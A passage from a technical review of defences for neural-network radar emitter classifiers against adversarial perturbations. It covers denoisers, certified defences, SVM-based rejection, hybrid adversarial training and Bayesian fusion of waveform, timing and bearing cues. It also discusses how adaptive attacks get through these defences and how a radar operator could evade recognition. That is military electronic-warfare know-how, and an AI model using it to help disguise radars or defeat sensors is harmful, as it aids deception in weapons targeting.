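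Liu and colleagues do not describe an attack on the denoiser and classifier together. Such an attack would be easy to compute, because the denoiser is a neural network and gradients pass through it. The 60 per cent figure has so far been shown only against an attacker who doesn't know that the denoiser exists.

That case still matters for ELINT because a military would keep its receiver's defences secret, although the radar's operator could guess that the receiver uses a published method.

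Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no perturbation below a stated size can change the network's answer. One technique, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of the input and calculates the guaranteed size statistically from the answers. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler think such guarantees are of limited use for radio signals because it is difficult to set a meaningful bound on what an attacker will send.

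### Refusing to name a signal

Neural rejection is a form of open-set recognition that uses the network's internal features to judge whether a signal resembles the training data.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, remove the network's final decision step and pass the features ξ to a support vector machine, a classifier that compares them with selected training examples ξᵢ. The score for a class is

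S(ξ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²) + b,

where yᵢ is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for all others, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. With γ = 0.01, an example at a distance of 10 contributes 37 per cent of its full weight, but one at a distance of 30 contributes only about 0.01 per cent. For a signal far from all the examples, every score is close to its constant b, which is normally too low for acceptance. The receiver rejects the signal if its highest score is below a threshold.

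The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They then computed universal perturbations against the complete system, passing the gradient through both the support vector machine and the network. An attack succeeded only if the system accepted the signal and misclassified it. When the perturbation had the same power as the noise, a tenth of the signal's power, the defended system was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network. This is stronger evidence than the two-step result, although the test used only 11 types of modulation and one network design.

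In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues combine rejection with adversarial training. Training with one large perturbation limit, ε, for every signal can reduce accuracy on signals near a class boundary. They therefore give each signal its own limit and raise it only while the network still classifies the perturbed signal correctly. They also soften the labels of strongly perturbed signals, so that the network is not trained to classify them with full confidence. This training separates the classes more widely, which leaves more room between them for rejection.

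The same study gives a good example of adaptive evaluation. An earlier defence by other researchers used an autoencoder to flag signals that it could not reconstruct well, but its designers had tested it only with perturbations computed against the classifier. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues attacked the classifier and the autoencoder together. Each step of the attack raised the classifier's loss until its answer was wrong, and the following steps reduced the reconstruction error until the autoencoder no longer flagged the signal. They also attacked their own system with similar knowledge of all its parts. When both defences were set to reject 10 per cent of clean signals, their own system performed better.

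Rejecting a signal keeps a receiver from misidentifying the radar, but doesn't identify it. Rejection therefore stops an operator from passing off a missile radar as a coastal radar, but an operator who only wants to avoid recognition still succeeds.

### Tests on radar data

The most relevant result from measured radar data is for a network that recognises aircraft rather than radars. It uses range profiles, which show how strongly each part of the target reflects the radar's pulse. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) defended this network with adversarial training, a denoising autoencoder at the input and an anomaly detector after the classifier. In tests on three types of air target and 6,000 measured samples, the combined defences cut the attack success rate to 9.2 per cent. Accuracy on clean data fell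 by 2.1 percentage points, and processing took less than 20 per cent longer.

According to the abstract, the attacks were the single-step method, projected gradient descent and a black-box transfer attack. The abstract does not state whether Shen and colleagues recomputed them against all three stages, so the 9.2 per cent may describe only an attacker who ignores the autoencoder and the anomaly detector. The attacker's position also differs from that in ELINT, because an aircraft would have to alter the echo of someone else's pulse, whereas an attacker in ELINT designs the pulse that the receiver analyses.

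A few literature searches in English and Chinese found no defence tested against adversarial attacks on a neural network that recognises radar emitters. The mixed-signal training, the two-step method, the denoiser and both rejection systems have results only on communication signals. The closest to a tested defence in ELINT is frame-period recognition, which Xie and colleagues tried on simulated radar pulses. That method uses no neural network, and they did not redesign the deceptive cycles to defeat it.

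Some papers use "adversarial" or "robust" in connection with problems other than deliberate attacks. *Attention-Enhanced Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification of Radar Signals* (2026) addresses differences between datasets, such as different sampling frequencies. White and colleagues intend BladeSEI for research into identification that is "robust" across receiver channels and recording sessions. For systems that identify individual devices, the review *To See or Not to See* (2025) lists defences including adversarial training, subtracting the perturbation and anomaly detectors. Some of those detectors separate authorised devices from foreign ones, so they depend on devices being registered, which an ELINT service cannot arrange for enemy radars.

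### Combining independent evidence

A receiver can also limit the harm from a deceived network by relying on other evidence. Suppose an emitter is either radar A or radar B, and both were equally likely beforehand. Three cues bear on the question: the waveform network's answer, the pulse timing, and the bearing history, which is the record of the directions from which the signal has arrived. For each cue e, the likelihood ratio P(e | A)/P(e | B) measures how much more probable that observation is if the emitter is A. If the cues are independent once the emitter's identity is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

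P(A | all cues)/P(B | all cues) = P(A)/P(B) × the product of the likelihood ratios.

If the waveform network favours B by 100 to 1, the timing favours A by 50 to 1 and the bearing history favours A by 20 to 1, the combined ratio is 1/100 × 50 × 20 = 10 to 1 in favour of A. This holds even though the network's ratio was the largest of the three.

The same arithmetic can go badly wrong:

| Situation | Waveform | Timing | Bearing history | Result |
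|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cues are independent | B, 100 to 1 | A, 50 to 1 | A, 20 to 1 | A, 10 to 1 |
| The receiver counts a second, identical pulse as new evidence | B, 10,000 to 1 | A, 50 to 1 | A, 20 to 1 | B, 10 to 1 |
| The bearing history only repeats the timing evidence | B, 100 to 1 | A, 50 to 1 | no new evidence | B, 2 to 1 |
| Radar A also copies B's timing | B, 100 to 1 | B, 50 to 1 | A, 20 to 1 | B, 250 to 1 |

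In the second row, one perturbation fools the network on both pulses, so the second answer adds almost no information. Using several networks on one pulse also adds little if the same perturbation fools them all. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* notes that most developers adapt existing network designs, which makes their models similar and helps perturbations transfer between them. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler averaged the outputs of six networks, three using I/Q samples and three using the signal's frequencies. Under their weakest attack, the average was right nearly 50 per cent of the time at high signal-to-noise ratios, compared with more than 60 per cent for their two-step method.

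The third row could arise if the bearing favours A only because the receiver had earlier used the same pulse timing to identify an emitter in that direction as A. Multiplying by both ratios then counts the timing twice. The bearing also cannot distinguish A from B if the same ship carries both.

The fourth row is the most serious case because the radar's operator controls both the waveform and the timing. The receiver assigns far higher confidence to the wrong answer than the network alone would have.

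A receiver can avoid such false certainty by allowing for deception when it calculates the ratios. Suppose the network nearly always answers "B" for a real B and does so for 1 per cent of ordinary As, which gives the ratio of 100 to 1. Now assume that a tenth of A radars use an attack that works 60 per cent of the time. The chance of the answer "B" from an A is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069,

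and the ratio falls to about 14 to 1. Even a network that never confused ordinary radars could not provide more than about 17 to 1, because deceptive As alone would produce a "B" 6 per cent of the time.

If those operators always change the waveform and timing together, the receiver should treat the two as one cue. That cue then favours B by about 17 to 1 instead of 5,000 to 1. The bearing history favours A by 20 to 1, so A leads overall by only about 1.2 to 1, and the receiver should report that it cannot tell A from B.

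To settle the question, the receiver needs evidence that the emitter doesn't control, such as an infrared image of the platform. *MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines radar, infrared and electronic support data in one network, with adversarial training, to help an anti-ship missile recognise its target. The paper reports a score of 0.8531 on an index that mixes accuracy, resistance to interference and speed, so the score does not show how much the extra sensors helped against deception. The network also learns how much weight to give each sensor, so a perturbation in the radar's pulses might reduce the influence of the infrared image. This could not happen if the receiver calculated a separate likelihood ratio for each sensor.
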